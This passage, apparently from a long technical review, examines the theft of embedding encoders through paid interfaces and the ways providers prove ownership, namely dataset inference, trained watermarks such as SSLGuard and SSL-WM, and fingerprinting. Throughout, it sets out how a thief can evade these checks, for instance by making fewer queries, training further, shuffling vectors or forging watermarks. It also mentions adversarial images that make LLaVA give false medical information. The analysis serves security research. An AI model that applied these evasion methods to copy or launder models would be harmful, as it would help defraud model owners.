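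The published tests may also understate what a determined thief could do, because they mostly apply one attack at a time. A thief could combine attacks by rewriting the texts, cleaning the embeddings and rotating the results. Rotation is free and cleaning reduces accuracy somewhat, but rewriting is expensive at scale. Requesting five versions of every text in Tamber and colleagues' attack on OpenAI would raise the query bill from $88 to about $440, and the thief would also have to generate about 3.4 billion tokens of rewritten text. Even then, a thief without the provider's secrets couldn't run the ownership test to check whether the watermark was gone.

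## Proving that an encoder was copied

A provider can also look for evidence of copying in the suspect encoder, without relying on a watermark in the embeddings it sold. The simplest way is to send the same inputs to its own encoder and the suspect one and compare the vectors. Separately trained encoders give the same input different coordinates, so close agreement is hard to explain without copying.

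To detect copied encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues centered each encoder's embeddings and compared them using cosine similarity. Copies of three image encoders had average similarities between 0.39 and 0.95, while independently trained encoders stayed below 0.02. But shuffling the numbers in one copy's vectors cut its similarity from 0.69 to 0.003. Their mutual-information score is robust to shuffling but separates copies from independently trained encoders less clearly. For a target encoder trained on images of house numbers, copies scored 0.94 to 0.96 and independently trained encoders scored up to 0.90.

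Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a thief can't hide by changing coordinates, or that an independently trained encoder would never have. One is the influence of the provider's private training data, and another is a secret behavior that the provider trains into its encoder.

### Private training data as evidence

A model usually treats the examples it trained on slightly differently from new ones. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot used this difference to build an ownership test for classifiers in *Dataset Inference* (2021). A classifier divides its inputs into regions, one for each category, and training tends to push the borders away from the training examples. The provider takes some private training images and some new ones, and measures how much each has to change before the suspect model gives a different answer. The provider can calculate this change from the model's weights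 or, if it sees only labels, estimate it by taking random steps away from the image and counting them until the label changes. If the private images lie farther from the borders than the new ones, the suspect probably learned from them, either directly or by copying a model that did.

The difference is tiny for any one image, so the test averages over many. Suppose the two averages differ by *δ*, individual measurements have a standard deviation of *s*, and each group has *n* images. The usual test statistic is

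$$t=\frac{\delta}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

and a value above 3 would rarely occur by chance. If *δ* is a tenth of *s*, reaching 3 takes 1,800 images per group. The signal in classifiers was much stronger. *Dataset Inference* reports more than 99% confidence with as few as 50 private images.

An encoder has no categories, so it has no borders between them. In their first attempt at an encoder version of the test, Dziedzic and colleagues used the training loss instead, because an encoder might match two altered versions of a photograph more closely if it had trained on that photograph. The test failed, apparently even on the original encoders, where the evidence should be strongest. With 10,000 images of house numbers, the p-value was 0.79. With 1,024 ImageNet photographs, the difference was large but in the wrong direction (*t* = −34), as the encoder matched altered versions of new photographs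 more closely than those of photographs it had trained on. The researchers suspect that encoders memorize less than classifiers because their training alters the images so heavily.

### A density model for embeddings

Later in 2022, the group published a version that works better, *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*. It requires a trusted arbitrator to pool the provider's data before training and set some of it aside at random. The provider then trains its encoder on the rest.

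When a suspect encoder turns up, the arbitrator divides the training data into two parts and runs the first part through the suspect. It then fits a *Gaussian mixture model* to the resulting embeddings. This describes where embeddings tend to lie as a sum of *K* bell-shaped clouds, each with its own center *μ<sub>k</sub>*, shape Σ<sub>*k*</sub> and weight *π<sub>k</sub>*:

$$p(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

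The researchers used 10 clouds for their smaller encoders and 20 for one trained on ImageNet. A high *p(z)* means that the embedding *z* lies where the training data's embeddings are dense.

Next, the arbitrator runs the second part of the training data and the held-out data through the suspect, and averages log *p(z)* over each group. If the suspect never learned from any of this data, the two groups are random samples from one pool and should score about the same. If it did, the second part should resemble the first more closely and score higher. The arbitrator declares the suspect a copy if a one-sided *t*-test gives a p-value below 0.05; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

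The arbitrator fits a new mixture to each suspect, so the suspect's coordinates hardly matter. If a thief shuffles the numbers in every vector, the fitted clouds are shuffled too. In the experiments, the test still detected copies after shuffling, padding and simple linear changes such as scaling. A random rotation might be harder to handle for the ImageNet encoder, because the researchers saved computation there by using clouds that ignore correlations between the numbers.

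The table gives the p-values for three targets, averaged over three trials:

| Suspect | CIFAR10 target | SVHN target | ImageNet target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 3 × 10<sup>−131</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−125</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−36</sup> |
| Copy, CIFAR10 queries | 8 × 10<sup>−60</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 0.0001 |
| Copy, SVHN queries | 0.007 | 6 × 10<sup>−41</sup> | 0.0003 |
| Copy, STL10 queries | 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 0.0001 |
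| Copy, ImageNet queries | 0.0004 | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.00003 |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Independent, trained on SVHN or CIFAR10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The test flagged every copy and no independent encoder, though one independent encoder came close, with a p-value of 0.08. For the two smaller targets, the smallest p-values came from copies made by querying the target with the same kind of images it was trained on. Those copies had also trained on such images, so their low p-values don't show that the trace came from the target. Copies made with other images are better evidence that it did.

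Their p-values may be less reliable than they look. The appendix gives much weaker results for what appear to be the same copies of the CIFAR10 encoder: 0.01 instead of 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> with STL10 queries, and 0.04 instead of 0.007 with house numbers. Both appendix values are significant at 0.05, but neither is at the 0.001 threshold that some watermark researchers use.

### How a thief can escape the test

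A thief can evade dataset inference by making fewer queries. When the researchers copied the house-number encoder with CIFAR10 photographs, the p-value was 0.06 with 9,000 queries and 0.006 with 10,000. The 9,000-query copy escaped detection and still classified 71.5% of house numbers correctly, compared with 75.1% for a copy made with 50,000 queries and 80.5% for the target. StolenEncoder and RDA make useful copies of small encoders with only 2,500 queries, but the researchers didn't test dataset inference on those copies.

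More training also removes the evidence of copying. The researchers continued training a copy of the house-number encoder on 50,000 CIFAR10 images with an ordinary contrastive loss. After 10 passes through the data, the p-value was still 0.000009, but after 25 it was 0.68. Making the copy had taken 100 passes, and the extra training requires no labels or further queries. The researchers didn't report how it changed the copy's accuracy.

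*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) shows how a thief can evade the original test for classifiers by training the copy on deliberately altered inputs, which smooths its decision boundaries. This lowers the copy's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points, though the thief may recover some of that with more data.

The encoder test also needs far more data than the classifier test. For one copy of the ImageNet encoder, the arbitrator needed 30,000 private images to fit the mixture, plus 10,000 private and 10,000 held-out images to compare. When the comparison used 5,000 of each, the p-value rose to 0.12. A provider that ran the test through a rival's public interface would have to send the rival 40,000 of its own private training images.

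### Honest encoders with overlapping data

Dataset inference detects whether an encoder learned from certain data, which is evidence of theft only if nobody else could have had that data. The experiments treated CIFAR10, SVHN and ImageNet as private, though anyone can download them. If a researcher independently trained an encoder on ImageNet, the test would probably label it as stolen, because it did learn from those images. The experiments excluded this case by training every independent encoder on a dataset other than the private one.

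Providers of commercial encoders are likely to have collected many of the same web pages. Suppose an honest rival trained on a share *o* of the provider's data. The average difference between the provider's training data and its held-out data then shrinks to about *oδ*, but the arbitrator can still detect it with more examples. If *δ* is again a tenth of *s* and the overlap is only 1%, the test statistic reaches 3 with 18 million examples per group. Microsoft trained E5 on 270 million pairs of texts, so a test on that scale is possible, and it would produce a tiny p-value for an innocent company. The arbitrator would therefore also have to compare the size of the difference with the differences for encoders known not to be copies.

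*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* reports that the classifier test can also wrongly flag an independent model trained on separate data from the same distribution. The encoder version should handle this case better. If the suspect saw none of the pooled data, the private and held-out groups are interchangeable, so false alarms should occur at the chosen rate of 5%. Nobody has reported an experiment that confirms this.

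This protection depends on the random split. The standard training and test sets for house numbers differ too much, so Dziedzic and colleagues had to split the data again. A provider that hadn't set any data aside might compare its old training pages with pages collected later. The later pages would mention new people and events, so any encoder, copied or not, might represent them differently from the old ones.

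*Stealing and Defending Transformer-based Encoders* reduces the overlap problem for vision transformers by combining dataset inference with a watermark. The provider uses a private subset of the data as a secret seed during training, then tests suspected copies only on that subset. If the subset is private, an honest rival can't have trained on it.

### Training a secret ability into the encoder

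Dziedzic and colleagues also proposed a watermark that the encoder learns during training. Alongside the usual contrastive objective, they trained it to encode whether an image's rotation was less or more than 180 degrees. A small network, the predictor, reads the answer from the embedding. To check a suspect encoder, the provider rotates some images, obtains the encoder's embeddings of them and feeds these to the predictor. If the encoder is unrelated, the predictor should be right about half the time.

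For CIFAR10, copies made with 10,000 queries gave a p-value of 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, and copies made with 50,000 gave 1 × 10<sup>−21</sup>. The watermark transferred even though the attacker hadn't rotated any queries, but it transferred weakly. Copies made without rotated queries led to the right answer only 54% to 64% of the time. When the attacker happened to include rotations, copies made with two of the three loss functions scored 74% to 79%.

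As with the watermarks in returned embeddings, a tiny p-value doesn't rule out an accidental difference. An independently trained encoder that scored 51% would also give a highly significant result with about 22,500 test images. The researchers report a score near 50% for an independently trained encoder, but a provider would need to know how much the score varies among many such encoders.

A thief could probably defeat the check by shuffling or rotating the copy's vectors, because the predictor was trained to read the target's coordinates. Training a new predictor on the suspect's embeddings wouldn't help much, since many honest encoders may also retain which way up a photograph is. The researchers argue that removing the ability from the copy itself would take as much work as training from scratch, but left testing this to future work. They reported no tests of pruning (setting small weights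 to zero) or fine-tuning. The provider also has to train the encoder with the watermark from the start, which is expensive if it already has a finished encoder.

For sentence encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed training secret downstream tasks into the encoder as watermarks. Each task must be regular enough for a copy to learn it from ordinary queries, but unusual enough that an independently trained encoder would not perform it by chance. Telling positive reviews from negative ones would prove nothing, because any good encoder can help with that. A completely arbitrary rule would be unusual enough, but a copy might not learn it.

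### SSLGuard and the simulated thief

Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*, showed how to add a watermark to a finished image encoder. The provider covers 35% of each of 100 secret photographs with a trigger pattern. It also keeps a secret vector *s* of 256 numbers and a small network, the decoder *G*, which turns embeddings into vectors of that length. It then fine-tunes the original encoder *F* into a watermarked one, *F*\*, by lowering

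$$-\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(F(x),F^*(x)\big)+\Big(\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(G(F^*(x)),s\big)\Big)^2-\operatorname*{avg}_{v}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(G(F^*(v)),s\big)$$

where *x* runs over ordinary images and *v* over the triggered ones. The first term keeps ordinary embeddings as they were, so customers lose little. The second makes the decoder's output for ordinary images unrelated to *s*, and the third makes its output for triggered images point toward *s*.

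To check a suspect encoder, the provider queries it with the triggered photographs and passes the resulting embeddings through the decoder. The *watermark rate* is the share of decoder outputs whose cosine similarity to *s* exceeds 0.5. Two random vectors of 256 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so a similarity above 0.5 is very unlikely to occur by chance. If the watermark rate is above 0.5, the provider claims the encoder as its own.

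A thief's queries don't contain the trigger, so a stolen copy doesn't ordinarily learn the secret behavior. Cong and colleagues solved this by simulating the theft. While adding the watermark, the provider trains its own copy, the *shadow encoder*, and adjusts the trigger and decoder until they work on that copy too. Across nine attacks on three encoders, the watermark rate in stolen copies was 0.90 to 1.00. Without the shadow encoder, the rate was 0.00 in all three copies tested, one of which still classified 94.5% of STL10 images correctly.

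The nine attacks closely resembled the simulation. The shadow encoder and every attacker's copy learned from STL10 photographs with a cosine loss, in some cases from the same photographs. An attacker who uses photographs of house numbers or a contrastive loss might make a copy that differs more from the shadow encoder. Sha and colleagues tested a watermark and other defenses against Cont-Steal, and concluded that the defenses were ineffective in most cases.

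The watermark holds up well when a thief has the weights and modifies them. After pruning or fine-tuning, the watermark rate mostly stayed at 1.00. The lowest rate was 0.50, after the researchers pruned 40% of one encoder's weights. Strictly, that misses the threshold, but no clean encoder scored above 0.00, so the provider could lower the threshold. Shuffling the vectors is a more serious concern, because the decoder, like the rotation predictor, needs the coordinates in their original order. Cong and colleagues tested noise and rounding but not shuffling.

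### Encoders hidden behind a classifier

The SSLGuard decoder needs embeddings, but a thief who builds a photo-sorting service on the stolen encoder may return only labels. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a watermark for this case. The provider trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to all images that carry a secret pattern, whatever else the images show. Any classifier built on the encoder should then put most of the marked images in one category, and the provider doesn't need to know the categories in advance.

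The provider checks how widely the labels spread, using entropy. In a ten-category task, 300 ordinary images spread evenly over the categories have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If 90% of the marked versions land in one category and the rest spread over the other nine, the entropy is only 0.79 bits. The provider measures the entropy *H* for several sets of ordinary images and for the marked set, then computes

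$$\text{outlier index}=\frac{\mathrm{median}(H)-H_{\text{marked}}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the entropies from their own median. An index above 3 counts as proof of ownership.

Across 22 combinations of encoder and task, including three text tasks with BERT, the index averaged 33.5 for watermarked encoders and was always at least 3.67, compared with at most 1.22 for clean encoders. The watermark survived fine-tuning of every layer, and pruning removed it only when the classifier had become nearly useless.

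Lv and colleagues equate an index of 3 with 99.7% confidence, which assumes that the index is normally distributed across clean encoders. Their own results cast doubt on this assumption, because two of the 22 clean encoders scored below −3, where a normal distribution would put only about one in 700. Scores that low would not lead to a false accusation of copying.

SSL-WM is meant for cases where someone, such as an insider or a hacker, steals the weights. Lv and colleagues explicitly left extraction through a paid interface to future work. The SSLGuard result without a shadow encoder suggests that the watermark would probably not carry over to a copy extracted this way, because the attacker's queries would never contain the pattern.

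A provider that never added a watermark can look for a *fingerprint*, a pattern of behavior that the encoder already has. *StegGuard* (2023) does this with one network that hides secrets in images and another that extracts them from the encoder's embeddings. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only the finished service's outputs. The paper presents it as an attack that reveals which encoder a company uses, but a provider could use it to find its own. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a candidate encoder gives the image nearly the same embedding as an ordinary photograph. Other encoders should give the two images different embeddings. If the service gives the same output for both images far more often with one candidate than with the rest, that candidate is probably the encoder the service uses.

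Preparing 50 such images took about a million queries to each candidate encoder, at an estimated cost of no more than $100. A provider could prepare them more cheaply for its own encoder because it has the weights. Fu and colleagues identified the hidden encoder in most of the services they tested and never named a wrong one, even when the right one wasn't among the candidates. But those services used the original encoders. The images exploit quirks of one network, which a copy trained on its embeddings may not share.

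### Fabricated evidence and the arbitrator

A dishonest provider could abuse dataset inference by finding out which public collection a rival trained on and claiming it as its own private data. The rival's encoder would then show the expected difference, and so would the accuser's if it had been trained on the same collection. Requiring accusers to register their evidence in advance wouldn't stop one who had registered public data.

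A watermark can be forged for an encoder that already exists. Lv and colleagues showed this on an earlier design, in which a secret pattern causes any classifier built on the encoder to give a wrong label. They computed a new pattern that had the same effect 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the genuine one. An impostor could present this pattern in court as their own watermark. To prevent this, Lv and colleagues suggest using a hash function to derive the pattern from the owner's name and a secret key. A forger could still find a pattern that fools the encoder, but couldn't work backwards to a name and key that would produce it.

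A thief can also add a second watermark to a stolen encoder. When Cong and colleagues did this with SSLGuard, both marks stayed readable, with rates of at least 0.98, so each side could claim the encoder. Lv and colleagues point out that the true owner can settle such a dispute by producing a version that carries only the owner's mark, since the thief's version carries both. This works as long as the thief can't remove the owner's mark.

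Dziedzic and colleagues assume that a trusted third party, such as law enforcement, runs dataset inference with access to the private training data and every encoder involved. This keeps the data from the suspect and prevents the suspect from giving false answers during the test. Some providers may be unable to share their data even with an arbitrator; *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* gives healthcare records as an example. A court would presumably also want some evidence of copying before it ordered a company to hand over its encoder, and the provider would have to gather that evidence through the suspect's public interface.

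Training records could help an innocent company defend itself. In a scheme called Proof of Learning, a developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training, and a verifier repeats some of the steps in between to check that they lead from one saved version to the next. Dziedzic and colleagues think this could apply directly to self-supervised encoders, though saving the weights and repeating the training takes a lot of storage and computation. A company that had trained its encoder honestly could show how it developed from random weights, while a thief's genuine records would show an encoder learning from someone else's embeddings.

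## What theft is worth when strong encoders are free

Stealing an encoder is worthwhile only if the attacker couldn't get an equally good one more easily. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that stealing CLIP made no practical sense, because anyone could download the original. Companies have since released free encoders that rival the best paid ones, so the same objection now applies to much of what providers sell.

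### Free and paid text encoders

The standard scoreboard for text encoders is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which averages results on search, classification, clustering and other tasks. These are average scores on its multilingual edition:

| Encoder | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | Free | 70.6 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (Google) | Paid | 69.9 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b (NVIDIA) | Free, non-commercial | 69.5 |
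| Gemini Embedding, previous version | Paid | 68.4 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | Free | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (Alibaba) | Free | 64.3 |
| Amazon Nova | Paid | 63.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (Google) | Free | 61.4 |
| Voyage 3.5 | Paid | 58.5 |

*Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reports the scores of the two largest free encoders as of October 2025, and Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports those of the paid services. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) covers two of the smaller free encoders, and Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) covers the third.

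Shanbhogue and colleagues describe Gemini Embedding 2 as state of the art on this test, but they compare it only with other paid services, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B had already scored 0.7 points higher. Gemini Embedding 2 does seem to lead on programming code, where it scores 84.0. The best model on the public leaderboard must have scored below 81 on code, because EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 78.7 and is within two points of it.

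The table leaves out OpenAI, whose most capable encoder is still text-embedding-3-large, which Tamber and colleagues copied in 2024. That encoder scored 55.4 on MTEB's older English search tests, and Cohere's scored 55.0. Tamber and colleagues cite a free encoder, built on BERT base, that had already scored 55.1.

Free encoders come with different licenses. Alibaba released the Qwen3 encoders under Apache 2.0, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, and that license allows commercial use. NVIDIA's *llama-embed-nemotron-8b* is for research and other non-commercial use only, so a company that sells search couldn't build on it. NVIDIA dropped that restriction for its next large encoder, released in July 2026.

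### How far to trust the scores

Gaps of a point or two on these leaderboards mean little. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that MTEB has more than 400 models with only marginal differences between them, and suggests that either the test is saturated or developers have fitted their models to it. It also says that researchers now routinely train on BEIR datasets, so BEIR no longer measures how well an encoder handles unfamiliar material. For example, the training data listed in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Embed-8B-BF16* (2026) includes HotpotQA and Natural Questions, both part of BEIR.

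Test questions can also end up in an encoder's training data by accident. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) argues that this is impossible to rule out when the training text comes from most of the public web, even if the developer discloses its sources. The same suspicion applies to paid encoders. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), a Gemini encoder put the right answer in its first ten results over 10 percentage points more often than its peers did. The paper treats this as a strong sign that the encoder was trained on closely related data.

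Benchmark maintainers have tried two remedies. The first is to track which models trained on the benchmark's data, which *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes as part of keeping results reproducible and checking how well they generalize. Schechter Vera and colleagues left out of their comparisons any model that had trained on more than a quarter of the test data. The second remedy is to keep some test data secret, as Hugging Face did in RTEB, a search benchmark described in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025). A model that has merely learned the public tests should do noticeably worse on the secret ones.

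NVIDIA reports that its July 2026 encoder led the multilingual version of RTEB. But the maintainers have temporarily removed the column of private results from MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, according to a notice there, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a lead comes from overfitting. Independent comparisons with paid services are also scarce. *HAKARI-Bench*, for example, covers no paid services from OpenAI, Cohere, Voyage or Google.

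Given these doubts, a paid encoder may work better on a company's own documents than its leaderboard position suggests. The company can test this on 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each, which cost 13 cents to embed with OpenAI's encoder. Such a trial is better evidence of whether the encoder is worth paying for, or stealing, than a half-point difference on MTEB.

### Images, video and sound

Free encoders have caught up on images too. MMEB-v2 tests encoders on 78 datasets of images, videos and *visual documents*, such as slides and scanned pages. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) reports an average score of 77.8 for the free Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B and 76.9 for the commercial Seed-1.6-Embedding. The free model leads by 2.1 points on images and trails by 0.6 on video, and the two are almost level on documents. WeChat's own 9-billion-parameter encoder has the highest average in the table, 80.6. For images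 alone, developers can also download Meta's DINOv3 and Google's SigLIP 2.

*How to Choose the Best Embedding Model for RAG in 2026*, a test by the database vendor Zilliz, rated Gemini Embedding 2 the best all-round encoder of ten, but a free Qwen model with 2 billion parameters beat the paid services at searching across images and text.

Only a few companies used to be able to offer a single encoder for text, images, video and sound. EmbeddingGemma 2 now covers all four and can run on a phone. With compressed weights, it needs 567 megabytes of memory on a Google Pixel 11 Pro, or 191 megabytes for text alone. This removes much of the privacy motive for theft, because a hospital or law firm can embed its documents on its own machines without stealing an encoder.

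EmbeddingGemma 2 is presumably much smaller than its paid counterpart, and it scores 8.5 points lower on multilingual text and 5.3 lower on code. Google's papers on the two models mostly use different multimodal tests, so the gap on video and sound is unclear. If that gap is large, an all-purpose service like Gemini's may be the general encoder most likely to be worth stealing. The attacks on Clarifai, CLIP, OpenAI and Cohere involved only images or text, so they don't show how hard it would be to steal such a service's encoder.

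### Copying with the owner's permission

Free encoders also appear to beat the published copies. The two were tested on different datasets, but both can be compared with OpenAI's and Cohere's services. On MTEB's search tests, the free BERT base encoder matched both services. On BEIR, the copies that Tamber and colleagues trained from BERT base scored 9.0 points below OpenAI's service and 6.9 below Cohere's. So an attacker who paid for one of these copies probably got an encoder 7 to 9 points worse than a free one of the same size. Part of that gap may come from training data, because the copies were trained only on MS MARCO, while the free encoder may have been trained on material closer to the tests.

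An attacker could do better with more data, and Google has shown how much better by copying its own paid encoder. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 to match the embeddings of Gemini Embedding 2, using the squared distance between the two models' vectors as the loss. They trained almost entirely with this loss on about 300 billion tokens of text, then only with this loss on about 2 trillion tokens that also included images, video and sound.

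An outsider would have to buy those embeddings. At Google's text price of $0.20 per million tokens, 2.3 trillion tokens would cost $460,000, compared with $88 for the query set in the attack on OpenAI. This estimate is crude, since Google may have used some examples more than once and the text price doesn't cover other media, but copying on this scale would still be expensive.

Even with unlimited access to the teacher, matching its embeddings stopped helping. Partway through development, a version of the model scored 52.27 on MMEB-v2, and more matching raised that only to 52.28. Switching to a contrastive loss and higher-quality data for the same number of steps raised it to 55.46. The researchers explain that the teacher's arrangement of vectors doesn't suit a much smaller student. A thief could add the same second stage, but would also need good training data, and someone who has that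 has less reason to steal.

A teacher does help a small model. Vujanic and Rückstiess's student beat a similar model trained without a teacher by three points. But the teacher can be a free model, such as Qwen3-Embedding-4B, whose embeddings Jina AI used in training its 677-million-parameter encoder. Jina's encoder scores 67.7 on multilingual MTEB, 3.4 points above Alibaba's own encoder of about that size, though some of that gain comes from Jina's other training. Anyone can do this without paying for queries or hiding from the provider, and with free teachers as good as Qwen's, a commercial service has little to add.

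### Indexes that already exist

A free encoder, however good, can't search an index of OpenAI's embeddings, because its vectors have different coordinates. Even a new model from the same provider may not work with an old index. According to Vercel's *Voyage 4* page, customers who move from Voyage 3 have to embed all their data again. A copy of the original encoder can search the existing index, and the query-only copy of Cohere's encoder scored less than a point below the original in search.

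Stealing an encoder to avoid re-embedding an archive saves most companies little. The most expensive copy of OpenAI's encoder cost $286, enough to re-embed about 2.2 billion tokens, or 2.75 million pages. Moving to a free encoder requires only computing time. NV-Embed-v2, a large free encoder, took 13.8 seconds to embed 2,000 short texts in the ESpeW experiments. At that speed, 100 million texts would take eight days and cost about $142 at the $0.74 an hour that Tamber and colleagues paid for a processor. Prices and hardware differ, but re-embedding a sizable archive evidently costs about as much as stealing an encoder.

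Compatibility matters more when a company can't embed its documents again. It may have deleted the originals, or have so many that replacing the index would interrupt its business. If the provider then withdrew the old encoder, a copy would keep the index searchable. The company would already have much of the training data, since each document it still has forms a training pair with its embedding. It might also need embeddings of some queries, particularly if the service, like Cohere's, embeds queries and documents differently, and it would have to collect those before the service closed.

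Schechter Vera and colleagues mention that an old index can also be kept by translating embeddings from one model's space to another's. The company could embed each query with a free encoder and convert the result with a map fitted to its stored pairs. Dar, and Jha and colleagues, showed that such translations usually find the matching vector, but ranking documents for a query is a harder test. Comparing the nDCG@10 of a translated free encoder with that of a trained copy would show whether the copy is worth training.

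Voyage AI has removed this motive for its own customers. Its free encoder, *voyage-4-nano*, has 340 million parameters and an Apache 2.0 license, and its vectors are interchangeable with those of the paid Voyage 4 models. A customer can index documents with the largest paid model and embed queries with the free one on their own hardware. Google's free encoder doesn't offer this because, although its training began by matching Gemini's embeddings, the last stage gave it a separate embedding space.

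The free Voyage encoder could also help an attacker, because it shares an embedding space with Voyage's largest model. This makes it an even better starting point for copying that model than the language model behind the target, so the attacker might need fewer queries. The attacker could also use the free encoder to check guesses when reconstructing text from stolen Voyage embeddings, which would otherwise require the service or a copy. Both possibilities would be easy to test.

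### Private data and further attacks

The free encoders learn mostly from public text and images. A company that has trained an encoder on millions of medical records or factory inspection photographs may have one that no free encoder can replace. Liu and colleagues expected providers to keep encoders secret because of the data and computing they require and because of possible misuse, such as making deepfakes. Misuse is a weaker reason for secrecy now that comparable general encoders are free, but the reason based on data still holds where the data is private.

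The published attacks provide little evidence about specialized encoders, since their targets, Clarifai, OpenAI and Cohere, were all selling general-purpose ones. Specialization alone doesn't guarantee an advantage. On CoIR, a set of code-search tests, Shanbhogue and colleagues report 78.5 for Voyage's specialized code encoder and 82.3 for the general-purpose Gemini Embedding 2. That result may not hold for fields like medicine, because hospital records are much scarcer on the web than code.

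Private data would also make the theft harder. An attacker without medical records would have to send public medical text or unrelated queries, and poorly matched queries produced much weaker copies in the experiments with house numbers. Another hospital, which has the most use for a hospital's encoder, may also be best able to copy it.

A free encoder can't replace a stolen copy for attacks on a particular service, because the attacker needs a model that behaves like the target. Of the reasons to steal an encoder, this is the most likely to last, but there is still only modest evidence that a copy works well enough for such attacks. A Cont-Steal copy was only slightly more useful than an unrelated model for building adversarial images, and Tamber and colleagues suggested manipulating search rankings but did not test it.

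### When the hidden encoder is a public one

Many companies download an encoder instead of training one, then train a small classifier on its embeddings and sell the finished service. An attacker who identifies the encoder can download it too, and gets an exact copy instead of an approximate one.

Fu and colleagues designed their method, mentioned earlier as a possible fingerprint, for this situation. It uses noise images made to imitate photographs for one candidate encoder, and checks whether the service treats them like those photographs.

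Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker can only query the candidates. To make one image, the attacker starts from random pixels and nudges the image in 100 random directions, forward and backward, to see which changes bring its embedding closer to the photograph's. Repeating this 100 times takes 20,000 queries. With a downloaded encoder, the attacker could calculate the best direction from the weights and wouldn't need to pay for any of these queries.

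The attacker then gives each candidate *i* a score *ζ<sub>i</sub>*, the average similarity between the service's outputs for the noise images and for the photographs they imitate. The candidate's score has to stand out from the rest:

$$z_i=\frac{\zeta_i-\mathrm{mean}(\zeta)}{\mathrm{SD}(\zeta)}>1.7$$

Suppose there are six candidates, and the service gives matching labels for 90% of the images made for one encoder and 10% of those made for each of the others. The mean is 23.3% and the standard deviation is 32.7%, so the first encoder's *z* is 2.04, which is high enough to pass, and the attacker names that encoder. If no candidate passes, or more than one does, the attacker names nobody.

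This rule needs at least five candidates to identify an encoder, because with *N* candidates *z* can't exceed (*N* − 1)/√*N*, which is 1.5 for four. It also ignores the size of the difference. Rates of 11% and 10% in the example would give the same *z* of 2.04, so a careful attacker would also look at the scores. Neither problem produced a false identification in the experiments, which used six public encoders and classifiers for CIFAR10, house numbers and food.

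Knowing the encoder made it much easier to steal the classifier built on it. Fu and colleagues report that this knowledge raised the stolen classifiers' accuracy and agreement with the original by a factor of 2 to 20. Accuracy can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or less, so the largest factors reflect how badly the attack did without knowing the encoder. They also identified the image encoder inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and studied how an attacker could use it to build images that make the model give false medical information.

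A service that returned embeddings from a public encoder would be even easier to identify. The attacker would embed a few dozen texts with each candidate encoder and compare the vectors with the service's. Even if the service had rotated its vectors, the similarities between texts would still match. If the company had trained the public encoder further, the match wouldn't be exact, but the attacker would still learn which encoder was the best starting point for a copy.

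### Theft and defenses outside research

Researchers made the copies in the published attacks on Clarifai, OpenAI and Cohere. Anthropic has described large-scale copying outside research, but the target was a chat model. Chat models are more attractive targets because their answers can be used to train another model to reason or write code, whereas a copied encoder has to compete with free ones.

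Reported incidents would be a poor measure of encoder theft. A customer who sends eight million passages to build a copy looks the same to the provider as one indexing an archive. If the customer uses the copy only internally, no outsider sees its embeddings. Someone who openly sold a stolen encoder would be easier to catch, but would also have the most trouble finding buyers while Qwen's encoders are free to download.

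Outsiders also can't easily tell which defenses providers use. The experiments on coverage tracking and embedding watermarks simulated the service, so they don't show what companies do. In a related case, OpenAI and Google changed their language-model interfaces after Carlini and colleagues extracted a final layer. A provider might keep a watermark secret, since an attacker who knew about it would try to remove it.

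Customers could detect some defenses, however. They could detect noise added afresh to each response by sending the same text twice, and a different secret rotation for each account by sending the text from two accounts. Voyage cannot be using per-account rotations, because its free encoder, which customers run on their own computers, produces vectors that match the service's.
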